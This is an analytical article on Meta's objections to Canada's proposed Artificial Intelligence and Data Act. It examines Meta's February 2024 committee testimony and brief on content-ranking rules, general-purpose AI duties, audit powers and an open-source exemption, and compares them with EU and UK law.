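# Meta's objections to Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

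## The bill and the amendments Meta was responding to, 2022 to 2023

On 7 February 2024, Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy for Canada, presented the company's objections to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a proposed Canadian law on AI in commerce, to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU). She objected mainly to a government amendment that would have applied AIDA's heavier duties to content moderation (deciding which posts a platform removes, restricts or labels) and content prioritization (ranking or recommending content, as in a feed or search results). Meta also objected to the rules for general-purpose AI and to a regulator's power to audit companies and access their systems remotely.

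Most of this was absent from the bill that the government had tabled twenty months earlier.

### AIDA in June 2022

François-Philippe Champagne, the minister of innovation, science and industry, and David Lametti, the minister of justice, introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022, according to the Government of Canada's *New laws to strengthen Canadians’ privacy protection and trust* (2022). The bill, formally the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, would have enacted AIDA and two other acts, one rewriting the privacy rules for businesses and the other setting up a tribunal to hear privacy appeals and impose penalties.

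The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act covered only the private sector. According to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, it would have applied to anyone who designed, developed, offered or ran AI systems in the course of international or interprovincial trade. It excluded federal institutions and anything under the control of the defence minister or the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies.

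The bill required a company responsible for an AI system to assess whether the system was a "high-impact system". If it was, the company had to take measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output, and monitor whether people followed the measures and whether the measures worked. It also had to keep records, publish a plain-language description of the system and its safeguards, and notify the minister as soon as feasible if the system caused, or was likely to cause, "material harm".

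AIDA defined harm as physical or psychological injury to a person, damage to a person's property, or a person's economic loss. It defined biased output as output that disadvantages a person, without justification, on a ground of discrimination that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits. Both definitions concern individuals, and neither mentions damage to public debate or society. This omission became awkward once the government proposed to cover social media feeds.

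A company that broke these duties faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater, if convicted on indictment, the more serious of the two ways to prosecute an offence in Canada. On summary conviction, the maximum was $5 million or 2%. Because 3% of revenue exceeds $10 million once revenue passes about $333 million, only the percentage mattered for a company of Meta's size. A company could defend itself by showing due diligence. Separate offences, such as recklessly releasing a system that then caused serious harm, carried fines of up to $25 million or 5% of revenue, and prison terms for individuals.

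The bill had no usable definition of "high-impact". A system was high-impact if it met criteria in regulations that the cabinet would write after Parliament passed the act. Regulations would also set out what counted as material harm, how companies should carry out their assessments, who could act as an auditor and how administrative penalties would work. A platform company reading the bill in 2022 could see the size of the fine but could not tell whether its products were covered. At second reading in March 2023, Green MP Elizabeth May called the drafting a tautology and asked, "When will we know what the bill means?" (openparliament.ca).

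### The minister's three letters

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) opened its study of the bill on 26 September 2023. According to the committee's *Evidence* (2023), Champagne's office and department had held more than 300 meetings about the bill, and people had complained that it was too vague. ChatGPT had also been released since the bill was tabled. At the committee's first meeting on the bill, Champagne promised to define classes of high-impact system, add duties for general-purpose AI, separate the obligations of developers from those of operators, strengthen the AI and Data Commissioner (the official who would enforce AIDA), and bring key definitions closer to those of the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

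Champagne told members at the same meeting that AIDA would not regulate harmless uses such as "deciding what music or movie we might enjoy". A week later, his list included the ranking of content on online platforms. The two positions are compatible if a film or music service is not an "online communications platform", but the amendments did not define that term.

Champagne had planned to hold back the legal text until clause-by-clause, when a committee votes on each clause and amendment. Members objected, and Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party pointed out that witnesses would be commenting on wording nobody had seen. On 28 September the committee adopted a motion demanding the drafts, and the dispute interrupted the Privacy Commissioner's testimony just after the opening remarks, IT World Canada reported.

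Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, then sent the amendments to INDU in stages. His letter of 3 October gave an outline, with no legal drafting for AIDA, but it already listed all seven classes of high-impact use, including moderation and prioritization. A second letter, on 20 October, supplied draft amendments for the privacy part alone. He sent the full AIDA amendments on 28 November, with a guide from his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, explaining the reasons for them. Meta therefore had about four months' notice that its feeds were on the list, and ten weeks with the text of the duties, before Curran testified. The committee had not yet voted on the proposed amendments.

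### Seven classes of high-impact use

The November text made a system high-impact if at least one of its intended uses "may reasonably be concluded to fall within a class of uses" in a new Schedule 2. The classes were:

1. decisions about employment, including recruitment, pay, promotion and termination;
2. decisions about whether to provide services to an individual, of what type, at what cost and in what order of priority;
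3. the processing of biometric information to identify people (other than to authenticate them with their consent) or to assess their behaviour or state of mind;
4. content moderation and content prioritization on online communications platforms;
5. health care and emergency services, apart from uses that fall under the existing rules for medical devices;
6. determinations by courts or administrative bodies about individuals in proceedings before them;
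7. assistance to police and other peace officers in their law enforcement work.

Class 4 applied to AI used "in matters relating to" either of two activities: moderating what people post or find on an online communications platform, such as a search engine or social media service, and deciding how prominently the platform shows it.

This wording set no threshold for size or degree of harm. The guide referred to systems that large platforms use, but the schedule did not mention size. A spam filter on a small commercial forum would have fallen into the same category as the ranking system of a global social network. The government's answer was that it expected the duties to scale with risk, so a low-risk use within a class would need little mitigation. Regulations could also treat different categories of system differently. How much this eased the burden would have depended on regulations that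 did not exist.

The cabinet could add, change or remove classes in the schedule, but first had to consider the severity and extent of the adverse impacts, the circumstances of the people who might suffer them, and whether another federal or provincial law already regulated the use adequately. Parliament did not have to apply these tests when adopting the first seven classes, though the department wrote that it had taken existing laws into account in choosing them.

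### Why the government included class 4

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada tied employment and services to the Canadian Human Rights Act and health care to people's safety, but it justified class 4, moderation and ranking systems, by their "broad and cumulative societal roles". The department argued that these systems strongly influence what people see online and affect Canadians' ability to express themselves. It granted that bias in them does not necessarily have an immediate effect on anyone's health, well-being or livelihood, but held that it can still damage fairness and autonomy broadly.

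The guide gave three examples. Language-processing systems can be biased against marginalized groups whose speech varies in characteristic ways. Systems without enough oversight have trouble with context and may treat people who describe violence they have suffered like the people who commit it. Social media algorithms can develop feedback loops through reinforcement learning (training that rewards a system for results such as keeping a user's attention), and these can harm users psychologically, particularly children.

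The passage makes an uneven case for regulation. Its first example fits AIDA's definition of biased output fairly well if human rights law protects the group in question, and its third fits psychological harm. The larger claim, about influence on what a whole society reads, fits neither definition, and the amendments did not change the definition of harm. An operator would have had to assess "adverse impacts", a term the text did not define, but would have had to mitigate only harm and biased output. The passage also cites no studies, so a reader could not judge from it how common or severe the effects were.

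### What a class 4 operator would have had to do

Section 10 would have applied to a company that built a ranking system for its own social network. Before first making the system available, the company would have had to assess the adverse impacts of its intended use and any other reasonably foreseeable use. It would then have had to set up measures against the risks of harm and biased output, test whether they worked, build in features for human oversight, and make sure the system performed reliably even in unusual conditions. Any machine learning model in the system would have needed its own data and bias measures and a model card, a document describing the model. The company would also have had to write an operating manual and keep records. Regulations would have set a deadline for systems already on the market.

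Section 11 required an operator to ensure that the section 10 steps were taken if there were reasonable grounds to believe they had not been. A platform therefore could not avoid those steps by arguing that it only ran the system and never "made it available" to anyone.

Section 11 covered systems in use. The operator had to keep identifying and mitigating risks, test its safeguards, have humans oversee operations, and give users a way to comment on the system's performance. It also had to publish a description of how it was using the system, what types of output the system generated, and what safeguards were in place. The section did not require operators to publish the algorithm, although regulations could require further disclosures.

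The most drastic duty applied when an operator had reasonable grounds to suspect that the system had led, directly or indirectly, to serious harm, or that its safeguards against serious harm were failing. The operator then had to investigate. If the suspicion proved right, it had to stop the system until better safeguards were in place, report to the commissioner, and notify the commissioner on restarting. The October outline had listed the reporting of serious incidents but no duty to stop the system. AIDA did not define "serious harm", and the guide's examples were death and bodily harm. Those examples are fairly easy to apply to a hospital triage tool, but it is much harder to say when a user's injury is an indirect result of the ranking in a feed that millions of people use. The answer could have determined whether the operator had to stop the feed.

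Sections 12 and 10.2 also mattered to platforms. Section 12 required a written accountability framework, suited to the size of the business and the risks, that covered staff roles, risk and data policies, training and the internal reporting of incidents. Section 10.2 treated a system as new if a change could create different risks or make its safeguards less effective. A company that often adjusts its ranking system would have had to check each change against that test and repeat the section 10 work whenever a change met it.

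*Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023), a law-firm consolidation of the old and new wording, shows that the amendments did not change the fines for breaches of sections 6 to 12. The fines would therefore have applied to the new and longer duties under the same section numbers.

### General-purpose AI

The amendments defined a general-purpose system as an AI system designed to be used, or adapted for use, in many fields and for many purposes, including ones nobody had contemplated during development. The minister's usual example was ChatGPT. The definition set no minimum for computing power, number of users or capability.

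Section 7 applied to whoever first made a general-purpose system available. That company had to put data measures in place, assess the adverse impacts of any reasonably foreseeable use, mitigate the risks, test the mitigation, include features for human oversight and prepare a plain-language description. If the system generated text, images, audio or video, the company had to make "best efforts" to let the public recognize the output as AI-generated, unaided or with free software. The government chose that standard because watermarking, which hides a detectable signal in the output, was still immature. A qualified third party also had to assess the company's compliance. Section 10, which covered hiring tools, had no such requirement, so the rules on this point were stricter for a general-purpose chatbot than for a hiring tool.

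Section 8 required the provider to give users the description, or to publish it if the system was open to the public. Section 8.1 treated a sufficiently changed system as a new one. Section 8.2 placed continuing duties on whoever ran the system, including human oversight and the same obligation to stop and report after serious harm. The reasoning was that checks before release cannot be enough, because users of such systems are encouraged to try things the developer never anticipated. A system that was both general-purpose and high-impact was subject to both sets of duties. The Logic's *Champagne seeks to bring generative tools, social media algorithms* noted that the amendments would make compulsory some of the main commitments in a voluntary code on generative AI that Ottawa launched in September 2023.

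### Audits and remote access

The 2022 version of AIDA already let the minister order a company to audit itself or hire an independent auditor, at the company's expense, if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe the company had broken the rules. The new section 15 moved this power to the AI and Data Commissioner, extended it to companies likely to break the rules, and let the commissioner carry out the audit directly.

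For that purpose the commissioner could enter any place other than a home, examine what was there, use the computers, copy data and remove things for examination. The commissioner could also test AI systems and models and order the company to provide specified information, including personal information and confidential business information. Subsection 15(2.2) created the remote access power by counting access to a place by telecommunication as entry.

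Section 15 allowed remote access only for an audit, which required reasonable grounds, so it created no standing connection to a company's servers. If the place was not open to the public, the commissioner could enter remotely only with the knowledge of the owner or person in charge, and could stay no longer than the audit required. The section did not require that person's consent or a warrant, however. The commissioner had to protect confidential business information but could share it with other regulators, such as the Privacy Commissioner and the Commissioner of Competition, if satisfied that they would keep it confidential except as needed to enforce their own laws.

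The commissioner would have remained an official in Champagne's department. The minister could request an audit, but the commissioner had to refuse and give written reasons if there were no reasonable grounds for one. The minister kept the power to order a system shut down, either after an audit if the company could not be brought into compliance, or at any time if there were reasonable grounds to believe that a high-impact or general-purpose system posed a risk of imminent and serious harm.

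## What Meta told the committee in February 2024

Curran testified at INDU's meeting 109 on 7 February 2024, alongside witnesses from Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft. According to the Canadian Chamber of Commerce's *Recommendation for further AIDA consultations with industry to refine the legislation* (2024), a letter to the committee dated 13 February, there were only five hearings on AIDA after the minister's amendments, and businesses could testify only at the 7 February meeting. Rick Perkins, a Conservative member, asked whether the government had consulted the four companies before it tabled the bill. All four said no, though Google's witness specified that this was to her knowledge.

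Meta's written brief of the same month, *Canada Bill C-27 (AIDA)* (2024), prioritized the three objections in Curran's opening statement and included redrafted text for the bill. Meta also used the brief to ask for a narrower definition of AI and an exemption for research and open-source systems, which Curran did not request in her opening statement.

### Class 4 and who decides what Canadians see

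Meta asked the committee to delete class 4. It argued in its brief that the high-impact list should hold only uses with a uniform level of risk, such as those that may produce "legal or similarly significant effects". In Meta's view, ordering posts in a feed does not meet that standard, unlike hiring, health care and policing, where a decision can affect a person's legal position or something equally serious.

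Meta's argument is stronger for ranking content than for moderating it. Meta wrote that neither use categorically carries the same risk as hiring or health care, but it denied legal or similar effects only for content prioritization. A platform that wrongly removes a shop's page can cost the owner sales, and AIDA counted economic loss as harm. Curran herself told members that millions of small businesses use Meta's platforms to find customers. Meta's demand for uniform risk within a class would also exclude the employment class, which Meta did not ask the committee to delete. That class was just as mixed, because, as Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services pointed out, a video call that blurs the background of a job interview also uses AI.

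Meta also warned in the brief that applying AIDA's audit and shutdown powers to moderation risked government overreach and limits on speech. Curran said at the hearing that if the rules on ranking were onerous, regulators would ultimately decide what Meta should show Canadians.

The amendments did not let officials order a particular post up or down. The pressure would have been indirect, because a company facing a possible shutdown order has reason to rank content the way the regulator seems to want. Curran said department officials had described the provision as a way to deal with misinformation. According to the House of Commons of Canada record, Perkins later told the committee that the department's deputy minister, Simon Kennedy, had said at a business breakfast in November 2023 that it was meant to tackle online misinformation. The department's published guide did not give that reason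 for class 4. If misinformation was the real reason, Meta had grounds for concern about the government's intentions, although AIDA's definition of harm would have made it hard to treat a post as harmful just because it was false.

Perkins asked whether class 4 was a "backdoor way" to do Bill C-11, the 2023 law that extended broadcasting regulation to online streaming. Curran said it was, but that she was not sure whether this was deliberate. She said the debate belonged in the online harms bill that the government was then preparing, where Parliament could argue openly about which content was unacceptable.

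Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois then asked whether Meta also chooses what people see. "Yes, it does," Curran replied. She said Meta's systems pick up signals about users' interests, and users can click "Why am I seeing this?" on a post to learn which signals led to it. Garon suggested that she was contradicting herself, since an online harms law would also regulate what people see. She disagreed, saying that Meta would welcome rules on content if legislators debated and set them, and that a government definition of misinformation would be easier for the company than arguing about it internally every day.

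That answer is coherent because it depends on who sets the limits and how publicly they do it. She was less convincing when she added that regulation through an AI bill would prevent Meta from explaining to users why it showed or restricted content. The amendments did not ban such explanations, and section 11 would have required platforms to publish a plain-language description of how they used their systems.

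### Would class 4 have covered a camping shop?

To show how far the class might reach, Curran gave the example of a Canadian company that uses an automated system to rank camping gear for sale.

Whether class 4 covered the company depends first on its ranking method. Software that sorts tents by price makes no inference from a model, so it would not have been an AI system under the amended definition, but software that predicts which tent a shopper will buy would have been.

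Whether class 4 applied then depends on where the ranking appears. The class covered content "found on an online communications platform". The amendments gave search engines and social media as examples of such platforms but did not define the term. A website where a retailer lists its own stock is a shop, and calling it a communications platform would be a stretch. A marketplace where outside sellers post listings and customers post reviews comes closer. If the same tents appeared in search results or a social media feed, class 4 would have applied to the ranking there. Class 2 also mentioned prioritization, but only of services provided to individuals, which do not include tents.

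So the retailer in Curran's example was probably outside the class, but it could not have been sure. In a speech reproduced on openparliament.ca, Perkins later quoted a broader reading from a submission by the lawyer Barry Sookman, that the bill would extend to "any digital service that curates or moderates" content. That reading would include the retailer. The department's guide referred to large platforms, but the Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) pointed out in a March submission that the guide had no legal effect. If the class did apply, the retailer would have had to do the section 10 work, even if recommending tents required little mitigation.

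The example shows a gap in the drafting. A definition of "online communications platform" or a minimum size could have closed it, but Meta's brief proposed neither.

### General-purpose AI

Curran told the committee that the duties for general-purpose AI looked too much like those for truly high-impact systems. She wanted Canada to follow international work instead: the G7's Hiroshima process, the OECD's work on AI governance and AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House.

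In the brief, Meta also objected that the amendments' definition of general-purpose *systems* really described *models*. In its redraft, Meta defined a general-purpose model as one that a deployer (the business putting it to use) must first develop further, and a general-purpose system as one that is built on such a model and can serve many purposes, either directly or as part of another product. The distinction matters in practice because the company that trains a model may not know that a customer will use it to screen tenants. The customer, in turn, doesn't know what data the company trained it on.

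The redraft then replaced sections 7 to 8.2 with a single duty for developers and suppliers to give deployers the technical documentation needed for their specific use, in accordance with future regulations. It would have removed the duties to assess risk before release, get a third-party check, try to make AI-generated content recognizable, and stop a system after serious harm. Meta described this as deferring the details until technical standards had settled, which was reasonable for watermarking. But the redraft deleted these duties entirely instead of keeping them in outline for regulators to fill in, and left a future government to decide whether to add anything beyond documentation.

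### Audits and remote searches

On audits, Meta asked the committee to strike section 15 and the two sections after it. It argued that companies normally share information with regulators without physical or remote searches. It said remote access would endanger users' privacy, create security weaknesses and expose trade secrets, and could put a company in breach of another country's privacy or online safety law.

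Curran went further at the hearing. She called the commissioner's power to access companies' data remotely unprecedented, even among non-liberal countries, and said the commissioner could use it "without any concern for privacy". The amendments did include a confidentiality duty and limits on remote entry, but Meta's underlying concern was sound because the commissioner needed neither consent nor a warrant.

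Meta's request also went well beyond remote access. In its brief, Meta said the audit powers should be excluded from the bill "altogether". Read naturally, this would have removed even the power to order a company to audit itself, which was in the 2022 bill that Curran told members was "actually quite good and quite workable". The commissioner could still have demanded a company's accountability framework and its own view of whether its system was high-impact, but would have had little means of checking either. Meta was nonetheless open to a more independent commissioner. When the Conservative Brad Vis asked whether the commissioner should report to Parliament instead of to the minister, Curran called it a great idea.

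### The definition of AI and the open-source exemption

Meta considered the amended definition of AI broad enough to capture any software. It based its own proposed definition on one by an OECD expert group and included six conditions, all of which a system would have to meet. The last condition was that the system uses its inputs or outputs "to iteratively improve its model performance".

Many AI systems do not keep learning after release. A developer trains a model, fixes its internal values (its weights) and releases it, and the model then works the same way unless somebody retrains it. Meta may have meant only to separate machine learning from ordinary rule-based programs, as its explanation suggests, but read literally, its wording would have excluded a hiring tool of that kind from the whole Act, along with most large language models.

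Finally, Meta asked for two groups of systems and models, "including their output", to be exempt from the entire Act. One group covered those developed and used solely for scientific research. Exempting this group would have changed little, because the amendments already applied AIDA's duties only once a system or model reached the market or went into commercial use. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) had also said in its guide that companies would not have to demonstrate compliance during research and development.

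The other group was anything released under a free and open-source licence "or a similarly permissive license". Meta argued that open release spreads the benefits of AI and makes models safer because many outsiders can test and improve them. Open release was also Meta's business practice. People could download and adapt the weights of Llama 2, its main language model at the time, after accepting Meta's terms.

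Those terms did not amount to an open-source licence. Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out had to ask for permission, which Meta could refuse. Nobody could use Llama 2 or its output to improve a competing language model, and a separate policy banned certain uses, including the operation of critical infrastructure. Fortune (2023) described the user limit as a way of locking out rivals. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, objected in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* that the licence discriminated between users and between fields of use, which an open-source licence may not do.

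Whether Llama 2 was exempt would therefore have depended on whether its licence counted as "similarly permissive", and under Meta's draft it had a good chance of qualifying. The draft's redefinition of general-purpose models exempted those whose licences let people "use, reproduce, distribute, copy, create derivative works of" them, and the Llama 2 licence grants its rights in exactly those words. The brief also explained permissive licensing with examples of what the developer releases, such as model code and weights, and did not mention restrictions on who may use them.

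If the exemption had applied, Meta would have had no duties under AIDA for releasing Llama 2, while a rival selling access to a closed model would still have been covered. A business that built a closed hiring product on Llama 2 would probably have been covered too, because it would not have released its product openly. Section 10 would have required that business to have data measures and a model card for Llama 2, but only Meta had the full training data, and Meta would have had no duty to help. This fits poorly with the brief's principle that duties should fall on the actor best placed to meet them.

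The European Union's exemption is much smaller. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it lifts some documentation duties but leaves copyright obligations in place and excludes models that pose systemic risk.

### A threshold for harm, and the complaint about vagueness

Curran's main proposal was for the law to set a material harm threshold, which she said would almost certainly capture the high-impact uses, such as AI that affects people's access to housing, jobs or credit. Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal, objected that legislators could not predict every use. She answered that they could set a general threshold and also name the uses that worried them most.

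She did not say how serious harm would have to be to count as material, or whether a small chance of grave harm would qualify. The brief contains no wording for such a threshold. It is also unclear whether a threshold would have exempted social media feeds, since the department's guide cited psychological harm to children as one reason for class 4. Meta would have had to show that the harm was not material, which is a harder argument to win than a request to delete the class.

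Meta's brief called the rules for general-purpose systems "vague and overreaching" but also objected to their "detailed, prescriptive obligations". Both complaints can be true. The definition had no minimum size or capability, so a developer might not know whether it applied, and any developer it did cover had to follow a fixed list of steps regardless of risk.

Curran's preference for the original bill is harder to reconcile with her complaint that the amended bill had no threshold for harm. The original left the criteria to regulations and had no such threshold either. She preferred it because regulations could wait for the G7 and OECD talks to finish, whereas the amendments would "box Canada into" its own framework. She could consistently have asked for the original text plus a threshold, and her exchange with Turnbull suggests that she wanted something like that.

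The brief, however, welcomed the legal certainty of a list and agreed that it should be exhaustive. Curran argued for a different kind of law, telling Turnbull that the threshold should cover an infinite range of uses and that the list could keep growing through regulation. Curran also gave two answers on election disinformation, at one point proposing to handle it by amending the Canada Elections Act and later offering it as an example of a use that members could write into AIDA itself.

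### Whether Meta wanted a law

Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party doubted that Parliament should trust the companies while it waited for better legislation. He reminded Curran that the US Federal Trade Commission had fined Facebook US$5 billion in 2019 for deceiving users about their control over their personal data, and asked whether Canadians had received any compensation. She did not know and promised to find out. She also said Meta was not arguing against a legislative framework, and that its position might differ a bit from the other companies' positions. She had already told Garon that self-regulation was not the right approach.

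When Turnbull asked whether Parliament should move fast, Curran said yes, if only to maintain public confidence in AI, and added, "Passing something is a good idea." She also said that Meta had asked to join Canada's voluntary code on generative AI and learned that it was only for Canadian companies.

Curran's best-known answer came when Iqwinder Gaheer, another Liberal, asked about compliance. She said Meta had the resources to meet AIDA's standard, but the costs would be incredibly high. Asked whether some products would not launch in Canada, she said "Maybe." She did not name a product or give a figure. IT World Canada's *Meta may not bring some products to Canada* took its headline from the remark. Members had reason to take it seriously, because Meta was already blocking news in Canada in response to Bill C-18, the Online News Act. Curran called the block a "compliance strategy" that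 evening. Masse asked twice whether Meta was studying how the block affected young people's exposure to misinformation. Curran said youth safety was a separate issue and did not say whether Meta was doing such a study.

Near the end, Garon counted the statutes that witnesses had suggested amending instead, including the Criminal Code and the Copyright Act, and asked whether this was a clever way of saying they wanted no regulation. Foster answered for the panel that they all supported good regulatory frameworks. Garon asked each company for a written list of the laws it would change, which Foster called "a significant undertaking". Garon's charge was only partly fair to Meta. Curran had endorsed a bill and urged speed, but the changes proposed in the brief would have removed the commissioner's audits, Meta's feeds and probably its Llama models from the bill.

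### Where the other companies stood

All four companies thought the bill failed to separate high risk from low, and wanted it to fit with international rules. Google's proposed remedy was the closest to Meta's. Jeanette Patell of Google supported a test of material harm and suggested factors for defining a high-impact system, including the severity and probability of harm and the scale of use. Amanda Craig of Microsoft also wanted a narrower definition of high impact. She claimed that a restaurant chain's system for reducing food waste would face the same requirements as facial recognition. That is doubtful, because a system built only for that job would be neither general-purpose nor in any of the seven classes.

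Amazon Web Services was the most sceptical about regulating AI across every sector in one law. Foster called it "a bit of a fool's errand" and preferred to rely on existing regulators such as Health Canada. Curran said Meta had also once advocated a sectoral approach, but she now accepted a general bill.

Amazon and Microsoft both criticized AIDA's criminal penalties, but Meta's brief did not. Of the four companies, only Meta raised class 4, although Google runs a search engine, one of the two services that the class named.

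## How Meta's claims compare with foreign law and other witnesses' views

Meta supported its objections with claims about what other governments were doing, above all in the European Union. Curran and Meta's brief repeatedly cited the EU's AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. Neither named the other relevant EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which passed in 2022 and sets duties for online platforms.

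### Was class 4 an outlier?

In its brief, Meta called class 4 "an outlier in the field of both AI and content regulation". Meta was right about AI regulation. The AI Act's Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. It does not include content moderation or recommender systems, which choose what to show each user.

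The nearest entry covers AI systems "intended to be used for influencing" an election result or how people vote. It would not ordinarily cover a feed that sways voters but wasn't built to do so. The European Commission's guidance on these classifications was still a draft in September 2026, according to EPD's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026).

The European Parliament had wanted to go further, voting in June 2023 to add the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to the high-risk list, according to the amendments on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Very large platforms are those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Enssib's *Le cadre européen de régulation numérique*, a French guide to EU digital law, lists Facebook and Instagram among them.

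The Parliament's proposal would therefore have covered Meta's feeds, but it was much narrower than class 4 because it left out moderation, search engines and every smaller platform. According to the National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act*, the Parliament would also have let providers of certain systems rebut the presumption that those systems were high-risk.

Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states dropped the entry before they reached a deal on 8 December 2023. The EU was still considering this counterpart to class 4 when Champagne announced the class two months before the deal, but had abandoned it by the time Curran testified.

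Meta was wrong about content regulation. The DSA requires all but the smallest online platforms to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use. A very large platform must also offer a version of each system that does not rely on profiling the user. Every year it must assess the systemic risks of its service, including those from its ranking and moderation systems, then reduce them and pay for an independent audit. These risks include effects on elections, public debate and the well-being of minors. These duties had applied to Facebook and Instagram since August 2023.

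Class 4 would thus have brought Canada closer to European practice on feeds, though in an unusual way. The EU placed the duties in a law about platforms, limited the heaviest ones to very large services and described the risks in terms that suit a social network. AIDA applied regardless of a service's size, and its definition of harm covered only individuals. The comparison supports Curran's view that the subject belonged in an online harms law, but it also shows that such a law can regulate ranking quite heavily.

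### Did AIDA go beyond the EU AI Act?

Curran said that AIDA went "well beyond" the AI Act in several respects. Amanda Craig of Microsoft cited a comparison by the Canadian law firm Osler that gave 11 examples of Canada going further than the EU (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence Number 109*, 2024).

The EU's AI Act sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers must write technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Only those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, must also evaluate and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. AIDA would have required a risk assessment and a third-party check for general-purpose systems of any size.

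Meta praised the EU in its brief for separating the two tiers, but its redraft of AIDA reproduced only part of the lower one. The difference soon mattered for Meta, because the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, nearly four times the EU threshold. AIDA as amended was stricter than EU law on small models, while Meta's version would have been far more lenient than EU law on the largest.

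The AI Act also has something like the harm threshold Curran wanted. Under Article 6(3), as reproduced by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, a system on the high-risk list is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must also show that the system meets one of several conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. AIDA had no equivalent. But the EU exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people, and personalized feeds work by profiling people. Meta's feeds would therefore not have qualified for the exemption if the EU had kept feeds on its list.

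In other respects the AI Act was the stricter law. It bans some uses of AI, applies to public bodies and covers schools and border control, none of which AIDA did. Its fines are higher too. Brad Vis asked the four companies whether they knew of any other AI law with fines of up to 5% of global revenue, and all said no. The AI Act text that member states had approved five days earlier allowed fines of up to 7% for banned practices. The companies' objection that AIDA's top fines came with a criminal conviction was better founded.

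Curran's claim is therefore right about particular provisions, including some that mattered a great deal to Meta, but it does not show that AIDA as a whole was the tougher law.

### Did France oppose the AI Act?

Curran told members that the AI Act lacked the support of countries like France, which wanted to give their own industry a chance to flourish. This was out of date by the time he spoke. Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) reports that the ambassadors of the EU's member states unanimously approved the text on 2 February 2024, five days before the hearing.

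The claim would have been reasonable in January. Agence Europe's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting* described a group of countries led by France still trying to change the text shortly before the vote. IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act* also mentioned reports of reservations in Germany, Italy and Austria.

France's last two objections concerned general-purpose AI. According to Open Future, France thought a transparency rule was too broad and the threshold for systemic risk too low, but it conceded both points. France's objections therefore gave some support to Meta's complaint about general-purpose AI but were not relevant to class 4.

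### Was remote access unprecedented?

Curran called AIDA's remote access power unprecedented and told the committee that the audit powers were at odds with the approach of other countries that had signed the Bletchley Declaration, naming the United States and the United Kingdom. The declaration is a statement on AI safety from a summit in November 2023.

The United Kingdom had in fact just created a similar power. Its Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, require platforms to show it remotely and in real time how their algorithms operate. Ofcom can also enter and inspect business premises.

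The EU, another Bletchley signatory, proposed an AI Act in 2021 that would give regulators full access to the data used to train and test high-risk systems, including through "technical means and tools enabling remote access". The final Act kept that wording. It also lets regulators demand source code if they need it to assess a system and other checks have proved insufficient.

During the negotiations, it was still undecided how much of a model outsiders could examine. The Commission had also proposed giving source code access to notified bodies, the organizations that certify some high-risk systems. The Parliament's amendments, published on EUR-Lex, would have replaced this with access to the trained model and its parameters, as a last resort and with protection for trade secrets.

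The DSA goes further still for very large platforms. The Commission can require them to hand over data and explain how their recommender systems work. It can also inspect their premises and order access to their databases and algorithms.

AIDA's remote-access clause had a precedent in Canadian law. The Cannabis Act of 2018 already treated remote access by telecommunication as entry to a place, with the same requirement that the owner or person in charge know about it. However, an inspector looking into a cannabis producer's systems would see much less personal information than one looking into Facebook's.

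Curran's claim was therefore false, although Meta could have made a narrower and better one. Under the AI Act, the company gives the regulator access, whereas AIDA let the commissioner enter without consent or a warrant. A compulsory DSA inspection requires a formal decision stating the inspection's purpose, and the company can challenge that decision in the EU's top court. AIDA restricted the commissioner more in one respect, by requiring reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. Under the AI Act, a regulator can get access to data and documentation if it needs them for its work.

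### Was Canada's voluntary code closed to Meta?

Curran said that Meta had asked to join Canada's code on generative AI and learned that it was for Canadian companies only. The first signatories, in September 2023, were mostly Canadian and included Cohere, BlackBerry and Telus. But IBM, an American company, signed in December 2023, two months before the hearing.

Foreign-owned companies could therefore sign the code by the time Curran testified. Officials may have told Meta otherwise a few months earlier, when the code was new, so IBM's signature does not prove her account of the conversation wrong. None of the other three companies at the hearing said it had tried to join. Amazon Web Services pointed to its White House commitments, while Microsoft and Google said they were focusing on the G7's code.

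### What became of the international frameworks

Meta wanted Canada to align with frameworks that were still developing. Several of them changed considerably over the next two years.

The White House commitments, which Meta and six other companies made in July 2023, were voluntary and had no enforcement system of their own. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave federal agencies many tasks on AI. One was for the US standards agency, NIST, to write a guide to generative AI risks. Meta's brief recommended waiting for this guide, which NIST published in July 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, leaving the guide as voluntary advice.

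The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its rules due to apply in stages until August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for listed high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, acknowledges that delays to technical standards and national enforcement bodies made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendments, which the Parliament approved in June 2026, also ban AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent.

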